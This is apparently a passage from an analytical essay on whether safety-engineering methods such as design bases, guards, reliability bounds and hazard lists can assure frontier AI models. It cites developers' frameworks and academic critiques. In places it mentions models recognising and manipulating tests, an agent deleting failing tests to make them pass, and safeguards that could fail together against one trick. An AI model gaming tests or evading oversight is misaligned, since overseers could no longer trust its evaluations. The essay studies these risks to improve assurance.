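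Relaxing a limit when competitors exceed it makes economic sense, because a cautious company that stops alone may give way to a careless one. But a limit that can be relaxed for this reason is no longer an acceptance criterion in the engineering sense. The 2,200 °F limit on nuclear fuel cladding, for example, does not rise when another plant runs hotter.

### How much margin developers keep

An AI developer needs margin mainly because models improve between tests. Google sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level, low enough that a model should set off the alert before it could reach the critical level without a fresh assessment. In an invented example, the critical level corresponds to a score of 100 on some test, models gain 5 points a month, and the next assessment is four months away, so the alert must go off at 80. If progress speeds up to 10 points a month, a model at 80 will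 reach the critical level in two months, halfway to the next assessment. Google would then have to lower the alert to 60 or assess models twice as often, and its framework provides for both.

Setting this margin takes forecasting as well as measurement, and Anthropic found the forecasting difficult. Its first policy called for a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence, according to its notes on the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026). It had relied on observation and rough estimates. The company thought this posed minimal risk at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly.

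By February 2026 Anthropic had a related problem with the threshold for automated AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Engineers who cannot tell how far they are from a limit can likewise do some of the work the limit would require before they reach it.

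Google adds another kind of conservatism by giving a model extra tools and computing time during testing, because outsiders may work harder than its own testers to bring out the model's dangerous abilities. This resembles the extra heat in the coolant pipe calculation, except that no regulator has said how much extra effort is enough.

### Simple guards around a system nobody fully understands

Engineers can also put the limit outside the model. In *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue that engineers normally need to understand a critical component almost completely before they rely on it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they would trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, called guards, some of which are conventional enough to verify thoroughly.

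To design a guard, engineers need to know how far the system can go before it is too late to intervene. Control engineers use the term viability domain for a set of states from which some available action can always keep the system inside safe limits. For example, a self-driving car heading for a stationary obstacle at speed v, with brakes that decelerate it at a rate a, needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 metres per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 metres. A guard that applies the brakes when the obstacle is 50 metres away will therefore prevent a collision at that speed, regardless of what the driving software would have done.

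The engineer who builds this guard can ignore almost everything about the AI but must know about the road. On ice, the deceleration might be only 2 metres per second squared, and the car would need 110 metres to stop. The guard also has to see the obstacle, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard on a real road often needs machine learning to do that. The dry road and the working sensor are therefore part of the design-basis envelope. A manufacturer can partly enforce these conditions by letting the car drive itself only in certain places and weather.

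A general-purpose model has no fixed operating conditions. One customer uses it to draft letters and another connects it to a company's servers, and its developer may not know about either. No formula like the one for stopping distance can show how close a conversation about microbiology is to causing harm, because the next harmless-looking answer might complete a dangerous recipe. It is therefore hard for a developer to define the states from which a safe outcome is still possible, and even harder to build a simple device that keeps the model within them.

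The developer can fix the environment for one use at a time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides protection by stage: isolated computers during research, close monitoring when staff use a model inside the company, and protection against misuse once the public has access. An isolated computer is the best candidate for a simple guard, since blocking all network traffic doesn't require interpreting what the model is trying to send. But blocking all traffic would make most commercial products useless.

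Developers use much more complex safeguards for public products. The plans Anthropic published in 2024 included four layers of safeguards against weapons misuse: controls on who gets access, filters that check questions and answers as they appear, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for finding and closing new loopholes. The filters are machine-learning models, and the monitoring might use a cheap language model to pick out suspicious material for a stronger one. This is defence in depth, but a trick that gets past one model may also get past another trained on similar data, so the layers could fail together, like the two cooling systems that shared a basement.

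### The case for an explicit envelope

A stated limit is easier to test than a general promise. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers rarely specify what their systems are meant to be used for, which makes it hard to judge whether they are safe enough. The EU Code addresses a similar weakness by requiring measurable tiers. For example, a developer that claims its filters will defeat biology graduates who each have a week to try can test this by hiring some, whereas no test result could disprove a claim that the filters are "robust".

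Such a test also shows how much evidence a limit needs. If 20 graduates try and none succeeds, the chance that another graduate like them would succeed could still be as high as 14 per cent, because at that rate all 20 would fail about one time in 20 ((1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To bring the figure down to 1 per cent, the developer would need about 300 attempts, all of them failures. The result would still apply only to graduates with a week, so it would not cover a team of experts with a year.

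Anthropic has one target of roughly this form. It wants its own staff to become better at finding ways past its safeguards than all the outsiders in its established bounty programmes combined. This target compares two groups of attackers and doesn't set a limit on harm, but it is more useful than most of the wording around it because the company could fail to meet it.

An envelope can also make clear who is responsible for what. Khlaaf and West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risks and society, through its institutions, should decide which ones to accept. Anthropic starts from a very different place but reaches a partly similar conclusion. It thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough.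 Neither argues that a written boundary would help divide the work, but this seems to follow. The developer has to show that its protection works inside the boundary, and somebody else needs to know that the developer isn't promising protection beyond it. Anthropic already plans something similar to address the threat of new biological weapons. It intends to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them.

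The argument about time applies most strongly to physical security. A company can retrain a filter quickly, but it cannot rebuild a data centre or vet its whole staff in the weeks between testing a model and releasing it. Under the EU Code, a developer must define a tier that its model has not yet reached, which gives it a reason to prepare early. Anthropic has begun research on protection against the world's best-resourced attackers, an aim close to Security Level 5, the top of RAND's scale. Google says that it cannot always anticipate what models beyond the current frontier will need and may choose the safeguards when a model reaches the threshold. Waiting avoids building the wrong safeguards, but works only for those that are quick to build. Software safeguards can also require substantial computing power at short notice. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about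 20 per cent of computing power.

Stating a limit also makes it easier to tell when a model or company has exceeded or moved it. In May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Previously, the only insiders it excluded were highly sophisticated ones working under a state's control. Readers could see exactly which attackers the standard had stopped covering, which would not have been possible if it had promised only "strong security".

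Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a harder test of this argument. The company considers the threshold met if AI capabilities are advancing, or it expects them to advance, at twice the normal rate, and AI doing the research is plausibly a large part of the reason. In Anthropic's example, if developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and use it 3 times as efficiently, the combined gain is 9-fold. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, so the gain is 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

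This threshold is more precise than almost anything else in the frameworks, but people still disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached it. The company reported in August 2026 that progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2. METR, which had access to the unpublished version of the report, concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but that they had plausibly crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures, although most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. According to a document dated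 9 November, its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other a trend. Stating the limit as a number let METR check Anthropic's reasoning and say where it disagreed. But outsiders cannot yet check the forecasts behind the November decision, since Anthropic has withheld some of them to avoid helping competitors. And a factor of 1.97 is not clearly within a limit of 2 when nobody can measure the factor to two decimal places.

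### Borrowed words

Khlaaf and West doubt that the language of safety engineering means much in AI. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and are mainly concerned with military uses. They accuse developers of "safety revisionism", by which they mean adopting terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" without the assurance that gave them meaning. A safety case for an aircraft or a reactor argues that the system meets a level of risk that society has already accepted. No such level exists for AI, so a developer can write a "safety case" and choose its own standard.

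They see the same selectiveness in comparisons between AI and nuclear technology. They say people in the industry invoke the urgency of the Cold War, with China as the new Soviet Union, but leave out the risk limits that engineers worked out during it. Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 1 death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. His figure is debatable, but it applied to every reactor builder and did not depend on any one company's plans for its next product.

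The criticism predates Anthropic's and Google's current frameworks but still applies to their acceptance criteria. It is less convincing against the frameworks as a whole, because the postulated attackers and fixed comparison dates are real constraints, and a developer that wanted only to appear safe would have little reason to publish them in such detail. Khlaaf and West also ask for established limits, but nobody can yet calculate the yearly risk of death from a general-purpose model well enough to compare it with Starr's figure.

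OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* is one attempt in 2026 to supply the missing assurance. It argues that developers should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of model misbehaviour. OpenAI calls a full safety case an aspiration and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. This use of the term "safety case" is at least more careful than the one Khlaaf and West object to.

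Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, goes further in practice. Its argument about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, consists of eight numbered claims, some with several supporting claims, so a reviewer can challenge one step without rejecting the whole argument. The company also lists ways the argument might fail. For example, models may have more hidden ability than it believes, their abilities may change suddenly with scale, or they may recognise tests more often than it thinks. The envelope depends on the assumption that none of these is true, and an engineer would want each such assumption in writing. The seventh claim, that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, is hard to support by testing the ways already on its list.

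## What can a few years of changing models show about future risk?

The public has used capable chatbots for about four years, and no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind developers' safety frameworks are meant to prevent. A developer might cite that record as evidence that current safeguards are good enough. The strength of that evidence depends on how many independent chances the models had to fail and how closely the next model resembles them.

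### An accident-free record

Suppose each trial has the same chance p of ending in an accident, and no trial affects another. The chance that n trials all end well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that fits a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value at which such a record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In the earlier example, 300 failed attempts by biology graduates put the bound at 3/300, or 1 per cent. To support a target of one in a million, a developer needs about three million trials without an accident. A single accident would raise the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million.

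Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain what 95 per cent confidence in such a bound means. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a failure-free run this long would happen at most 5 per cent of the time. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability also requires an estimate of how likely each failure rate was before testing began.

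For accidents that could happen at any moment, the bound depends on the length of the record rather than the number of trials. If catastrophes occur at a steady rate of λ a year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−λT), and the 95% upper bound on λ after T years without one is about 3/T. Four years without a catastrophe therefore show only that the rate is below about 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months. For a model that has been in use for half a year, the bound is six a year. Hardly anyone thinks the rate is that high, but the evidence for a lower rate must come from outside the record.

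Counting conversations instead of years does not lower the bound on next year's catastrophes, even though there have been so many conversations. Suppose people had 4 billion conversations with AI models over the four years, at a steady 1 billion a year. The bound is then 0.75 catastrophes per billion conversations. If people have another billion conversations next year, the bound for that year is 0.75, the same as when counting years. If they have 4 billion, it rises to three. The conversations are also not independent, since one published trick for evading a model's safeguards may work in thousands of them.

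### How much testing would be enough?

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

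They imagine an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. An observer must watch it run for a billion hours without failure, which is more than 100,000 years, before the odds are even that it will do so for another billion. The table illustrates both formulas by applying them to a record of catastrophes.

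| Length of clean record | 95% upper bound on the yearly rate | Chance of a catastrophe next year, starting from ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 | 67% |
| 4 years | 0.75 | 20% |
| 30 years | 0.1 | 3.2% |
| 300 years | 0.01 | 0.3% |

The last column assumes complete ignorance about AI, which nobody has, so it is not a forecast. But nearly all the confidence in a long run without failure has to come from prior knowledge. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone wants to be 50% confident that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000. That person must already have that confidence before the test starts, and needs scientific grounds for it.

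Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In data from one command and control system, the average time between failures rose about 3.7-fold while total testing time rose nearly 12-fold. Testers tend to find the common faults first, and then have to wait for the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Searches for dangerous behaviour in AI models probably have the same diminishing returns, although nobody has comparable figures for them.

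Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on this work and complained that readers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They say the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Cheap computing has since allowed engineers to simulate far more tests, and the main doubt is now whether the test set-up and the check on the results can be trusted. This doubt applies strongly to AI. A developer can run three million test conversations, but the model may recognise some of them as tests, a possibility that Anthropic has acknowledged. If a model behaves better when tested, trials without failures would prove little about its behaviour elsewhere.

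One solution is to rely less on the doubtful component. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which assessors never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. Separate safety equipment had to supply the remaining protection. Engineers similarly limit how much they rely on the coolant pipe and back it up with separate equipment.

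### When a new model arrives

Every calculation so far assumes that the system stays the same. Zhao and colleagues, who study self-driving cars, use a constant failure rate only for a finished version of the car in unchanging conditions. In their view, thoroughly retraining a component may change the rate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) goes further, saying that it is probably infeasible to support a reliability claim with data from earlier versions of machine-learning software, because nobody can explain the models well enough.

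Even a small repair can make a system's operating record a poor guide to its future reliability. A bad fix may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the system. They see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards. A new generation of AI models is a far larger change than a bug fix, so on the strictest view a newly released model has no operating record.

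Successive models from one developer share methods, staff, safeguards and probably much of their training data, so we should be able to learn something about one from years of experience with the others. The sceptic's view is therefore too strict, and the natural reply is that evidence carries over to the extent that the models are similar.

Littlewood and Strigini considered a version of this reply for software built with a method that had always worked before. If n products out of n have succeeded, and the observer began with no idea of the success rate, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer with ten models and no catastrophe, that is 11/12, which leaves an 8 per cent chance that the eleventh causes one. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the eleventh model belongs to the same population as the first ten. Checking that assumption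 would require a convincing measure of similarity between products. Littlewood and Strigini knew of none for software, and AI developers have no accepted one either.

### How much of the old evidence carries over?

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) quantifies how evidence of safety can partly carry over to new conditions. It considers a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and will now drive through the summer in the same city. The assessor in this example is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because difficult situations make up 9 per cent of summer driving, compared with 14 per cent of winter driving. The assessor is also 80 per cent confident, for each season, that the car fails in fewer than one situation in 10,000.

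The assessor wants to claim that the summer failure rate is below one in 1,000. Many sets of prior beliefs fit those few assumptions, so the method uses whichever set gives the least confidence in the claim. After 200 clean situations in summer and no winter record, the assessor can be 84.4 per cent confident. Adding 1,000 clean situations from the earlier winter raises this only to about 89.9 per cent. The paper calculates that these 1,000 winter situations replace about 120 summer ones, so roughly eight winter situations are worth one summer situation.

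More winter driving would eventually add almost nothing to the assessor's confidence. The assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that summer is worse than winter, and even perfect knowledge of winter would not remove that doubt.

The example is also much easier than the AI case because the car itself does not change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system for future work. A developer would struggle to defend the "no worse" assumption when the new model is more capable than the old one, because greater capability makes misuse more dangerous. The assumption is more plausible for a smaller, cheaper version of a model already in use.

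An old model's safety record counts towards a new model only if the chance of a catastrophe is no higher with the new model, given the people who will use it and the tools they will connect it to. Similar designs or similar average test scores are not enough to show this. Whether the condition holds depends on why the old record was clean. If the old model lacked the knowledge to help someone build a biological weapon, its record is no evidence about a successor that has that knowledge. If filters stopped every serious attempt and the successor has the same filters, the record is stronger evidence, though a more capable model may give dangerous answers that the filters don't detect. If nobody made a serious attempt, the record is weak evidence even about the old model.

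Evidence about protection outside the model should therefore stay valid longest. Zhao and colleagues accept a similar argument for cars. If a simple safety system, such as one that brings the car to a halt, keeps the overall failure rate low, that rate may stay roughly constant while the learning software changes. They call this a first approximation, because new software also changes the failures that the safety system has to catch.

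Conventional engineers can also build trust by changing one small part at a time and leaving each version in service long enough to build a convincing record. Littlewood and Strigini approve of this where feasible but warn that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another. AI developers would find it hard to follow this approach because training a new model can change its behaviour everywhere at once, and they often release a successor within months.

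### The chance that the analysis is wrong

If the record cannot show that a risk is tiny, a developer might try to calculate it from an understanding of the system, as reactor analysts do for sequences of failures that have never happened. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a calculation gives only the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

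P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a safety analysis puts the risk at one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance of a serious error in the analysis, and that the risk would be one in 1,000 if there were one. The total is

0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The real risk is about eleven times the calculated one, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the possible error. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a billion would still leave the total at about 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. Halving the chance of an error would reduce the total much more, to about 6 × 10⁻⁶.

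A 1 per cent chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. The error may be in the arithmetic, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. It may also be in the model of the problem, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out the contribution of lithium-7.

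Their main case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN in Geneva, but their example of a proven flaw in a safety argument comes from an older accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that the Brookhaven accelerator might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate of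 the risk was still tiny. For the same reason, an accident-free record for AI is weaker evidence of safety if the feared catastrophe is human extinction.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, an error probably means that the true risk is higher, because almost any other value is higher. They accept that in general an error could equally mean that the risk is lower than calculated. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme example of a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, though the chance that he had made a mistake was surely greater than that.

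Another objection is that some chance of error always remains, so no safety argument could be good enough. Their answer is to use several independent arguments. A later analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider had three, each of which mattered only if the one before it failed. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, all three would fail one time in a million. AI developers may find independence hard to achieve, because several arguments for one model's safety may all rely on the same tests.

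The weak point is the risk if the analysis is wrong, which Ord and colleagues admit is usually the hardest number to estimate. Littlewood and Strigini mention a cautious alternative for engineering, which is to assume that the system fails whenever an assumption behind its design is false. In the worked case, that would raise the total from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1 per cent, a factor of roughly 900. This difference depends on the risk if the analysis is wrong, which nobody has measured.

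The argument also matters only for very small estimates. If someone thinks the risk from an AI model is 10 per cent, allowing for a flaw of this size hardly changes that figure. Ord and colleagues' point about margin is more useful for a design basis. They say conservative estimates are not sufficient, because such estimates use pessimistic values within a theory and a model that may themselves be wrong. The extra heat in the coolant pipe calculation has the same limitation.

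### Adding imagined events to the record

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the risk of AI catastrophes that have not happened by writing detailed stories about them and asking insurance underwriters to price each one. The US government already does this for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

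The method sorts possible catastrophes into three categories: those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but that have not occurred, and those that have occurred. In each round, one group writes a scenario, which moves an event from the first category to the second. A separate group of underwriters then estimates how often the event would happen and how much damage it would do. The organisers add this estimate to the one from real incidents, publish the combined estimate and start another round. Keeping the groups separate lets the underwriters assign a very low frequency to a frightening but far-fetched scenario.

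Their estimator adds up frequency times average loss, λξ, over both the observed and the imagined events. An analyst who relies on history estimates frequency as the number of events divided by the years of observation. For a catastrophe that has never happened, that is zero divided by four, or zero, however short the record. Carpenter and colleagues allow that such an analyst may still pick up a fraction π of the imagined risk by casual thinking. Compared with their estimator, the history-only analyst is then out by

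(π − 1)λξ

Suppose, using invented figures, that real AI incidents cost $20 million a year. Underwriters judge that an imagined catastrophe would happen once in 200 years and cost $20 billion, which adds $100 million a year and brings the full estimate to $120 million. An analyst who counts only 30 per cent of that added $100 million would estimate $50 million, which is $70 million too low.

"Too low" here means lower than the underwriters' figure, which may itself be wrong. The basic model assumes that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, although Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that without a real catastrophe there is "no reality check". If the underwriters exaggerate the frequency tenfold, the true contribution is $10 million a year, and the analyst who uses only history is much closer. Carpenter and colleagues discuss such overreaction and think sceptical underwriters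 would reduce it, but that depends on how well the underwriters judge events nobody has seen.

To keep the mathematics manageable, the paper also assumes that catastrophes arrive at random, independently of earlier ones, and that nobody forgets a scenario once it is written down. It acknowledges that real disasters may come in clusters, for instance after attackers discover a new method, and that a misaligned AI might choose actions because humans had not imagined them. The estimate excludes unimagined events, and the paper warns that people who have written many scenarios may underestimate what remains.

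The proposal is still more useful than an estimate of zero. A developer could also use the scenarios as candidates for the postulated events in a design basis, without having to trust the underwriters' frequencies. This use is an inference, since Carpenter and colleagues aim to estimate risk and find ways to reduce it.

### Why insurers cannot wait for the data

Insurers usually handle a new hazard by selling limited cover, collecting data on losses and expanding cover as their models improve. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that this will not work for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human oversight. Actuarial models need losses that are stable or change gradually, but agents' abilities, uses and weaknesses change within months. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an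 interest in this market, though the argument does not promote conventional insurance.

Their limited data look encouraging at first. From 2023 to 2025, their index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while their index of usage grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent over the two years. They caution that the data are noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

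The worst incidents seem to be getting worse, however. In 2022, the typical story was an airline's chatbot inventing a refund policy, but by 2025 families were suing AI companies over deaths. A falling rate of minor incidents can therefore give a misleading picture of the rare, severe ones that a design basis is for. Losses may also arrive together, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments and one defect could affect thousands of policyholders at once. If an insurer has 1,000 policies on the same model and none has led to a claim, its evidence is closer to one trial than to 1,000 independent ones.

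Trout and colleagues still think the risk can be priced. They note that insurers priced nuclear power remarkably accurately by the 1970s with very little data, and they want AI insurers to base premiums partly on tests of each system's current performance and on how much customers use it. They exclude the largest catastrophes, such as AI-enabled bioterrorism, which they think private insurers could barely cover.

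Tests are more up to date than claims data, but an insurer still has to assume that the results predict losses, and it has little loss data to check this against. Reactors also stay much the same for decades, which gave nuclear insurers an advantage that AI insurers lack. A twelve-month policy on an AI agent may outlast the model that the insurer tested before signing the policy.

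## Can the dangerous events be listed in advance?

A design basis protects only against the events on its list, so designers have to anticipate the right ones. Reactor engineers had decades to improve their list and still left out important events. AI developers have to write their list for models whose abilities they often discover only after training.

Touzet and colleagues make the most direct published objection. They argue that choosing a finite list of design-basis accidents in advance is unworkable for advanced AI, because developers do not understand a model the way engineers understand a reactor.

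Part of the objection is that a list of credible accidents would be incomplete and would keep changing, because people use the same model in many different settings and new abilities sometimes appear that nobody predicted. Models can also find ways around rules, so even a well-drawn boundary may not hold. In specification gaming, a system does what its instructions literally require but defeats their purpose. For example, a coding agent told to make every test pass might delete the tests that fail. Finally, nobody can safely stage a loss of human control to test the safeguards, and researchers don't know which measurable features of a model would indicate that one was coming.

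Design-basis reasoning can work for a system with a wide range of possible behaviour. A reactor can fail in countless ways, but designers manage with a short list because a few severe cases cover many milder ones. Engineers can search for the worst pipe break because breaks differ in a few measurable respects, such as size and location. Requests to an AI model don't vary in such a simple way, and a model that refuses all help with a nerve agent may still help with a virus. This comparison, which Touzet and colleagues do not make, suggests that the lack of an identifiable worst case is a bigger problem than the number of possible events.

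The other two parts of the objection are harder to answer. Unlike a reactor accident caused by loss of coolant, an AI incident may involve an adversary looking for gaps in the safety rules. Like AI developers, reactor engineers avoid staging the worst accident, but they can heat a piece of cladding in a laboratory and use known physics to work out what would happen in a full core. AI developers have no equally trusted way to predict a catastrophe from a small test.

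Touzet and colleagues nevertheless want some deterministic requirements for AI, because they think some of its harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. Other industries have such requirements. An aircraft manufacturer, for instance, must show that a plane can still climb if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off, however rarely that happens. Touzet and colleagues reject the usual method for present models but still want the kind of guarantee it provides, and they look to a different kind of AI to supply it.

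### Writing the list for a regulator

*Certified Safe* (2024) runs into a similar difficulty with a more practical proposal. It proposes requiring American developers to get a regulator's approval before they train and release their largest models, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of new types of aircraft. During training, the regulator and the developer would draw up a "certification basis", a list of requirements for the finished model. The developer would then run experiments to show that the model meets each one.

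Each aircraft requirement addresses a way that something could go wrong. For example, a flight attendant must have an emergency way into the cockpit in case both pilots collapse. The FAA's rules for large airliners contain thousands of such requirements. A list for AI would need different versions for public access, use inside the company, military use and the release of a model's weights, and it would change often. *Certified Safe* treats this as mostly a resource problem that enough staff could handle.

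*Certified Safe* regards the completeness of the list as a much deeper problem. People have decades of experience with large-scale harm in aviation and medicine but not in AI, so some harms may remain unforeseen until they occur. Regulators may also assume that nothing much worse than past harms can happen. The paper takes this worry from Carpenter and Ezell, who later proposed that underwriters price imagined catastrophes.

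A list can also fail even when every item on it is correct. Suppose a regulator sets separate limits on a model's knowledge of biology, its ability to work unsupervised and its skill at deceiving people. A model might stay just under all three limits and still be dangerous because it combines these abilities. Adding an item for each pair of abilities would help, but 20 abilities make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The regulator would have to decide which combinations to test, and that takes the same foresight as writing the original list.

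The approval scheme eases one of the difficulties that Touzet and colleagues describe, because a list drawn up for one model during its training does not have to stay valid for the next. But the list still has to be good enough when the regulator uses it, and *Certified Safe* also expresses doubt that developers could yet produce reliable experiments to match each requirement.

### The risk that is not on the list

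Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers try to manage the dangers they can name but never estimate the total danger. The three published through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, though they speak only for themselves. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where a sensible person avoids the mines a detector finds, tries to build a better detector, and allows for the mines it misses. They found almost nothing in the frameworks that allowed for dangers developers had not identified.

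A small sum shows why this matters. Suppose a developer has listed four threats, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and everything it has not listed adds another 2 per cent. The total is about 6 per cent. If safeguards cut each listed threat tenfold, the total falls to 2.4 per cent. A second tenfold cut brings it only to 2.04 per cent. By then the developer's reports on the listed threats would look excellent, and nearly all of the danger would be somewhere else. (The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real size of the unlisted part.)

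The best example Collman and colleagues give of how a list goes wrong is capability thresholds. Google looks for the minimum set of capabilities that a model would need to cause a given harm, but they argue that there may be no single minimum. A model might help to engineer a pathogen because it has the practical knowledge of an experienced biologist, because it can learn any skill quickly, or because it is very good at planning and delegating. A test for biological knowledge would detect only the first. Abilities also tend to improve together, so a model that crosses a listed threshold may have crossed an unlisted one at about the same time.

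They reviewed frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025, and all the main ones have changed since. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is from May 2026. The table compares some of their criticisms with the current documents.

| Criticism | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers only dangers the developer can name | Still applies: four named thresholds | Still applies: thresholds come from the "main foreseeable paths" to harm | Still applies: four categories of foreseeable risk |
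| Gives no estimate of total risk | Partly answered: reports must assess overall risk | Still applies: judges risk by type of capability | Partly answered: estimates probability and severity for three categories |
| Sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk | Still applies | Still applies | Still applies |
| Treats a test result as the most a model can do | Partly answered: warns that models may detect and manipulate tests | Partly answered: gives models extra tools and computing time | Answered: treats a single round of testing as a lower bound |

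Anthropic has moved furthest towards what Collman and colleagues asked for. Its policy requires reports to assess the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it, but it does not require numerical estimates. Google has made a narrower correction. Its earlier framework treated automated AI research mainly as something that outsiders might misuse. The critics pointed out that the greater danger was inside the companies doing the research, and Google now groups automated AI research with misalignment.

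The lists have also grown. Anthropic left out highly persuasive models, saying it did not yet understand the danger well enough, and Collman and colleagues criticised the omission. Google and OpenAI now both have a category for harmful manipulation, although OpenAI has only begun to work out how to assess it. Anthropic's current thresholds still do not include it. A regulator could learn something by combining the three companies' lists, since one may include a danger that another omits.

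The criticism still applies most clearly to Google's rule for models below every threshold. Google considers the risk of further developing and releasing such a model acceptable because the model should lack the abilities needed for serious harm. This is deterministic reasoning in its simplest form, and its reliability depends on the list of thresholds.

OpenAI's treatment of its model Astra shows how caution can help with a danger that is on the list. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The results behind this were only a few days old. By 1 September, it had enough evidence to conclude that Astra had reached the level. As its framework describes, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this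 out. This guards well against a missed or ambiguous test result, but only for abilities that the developer has thought to ask about.

### How nuclear regulators repaired their list

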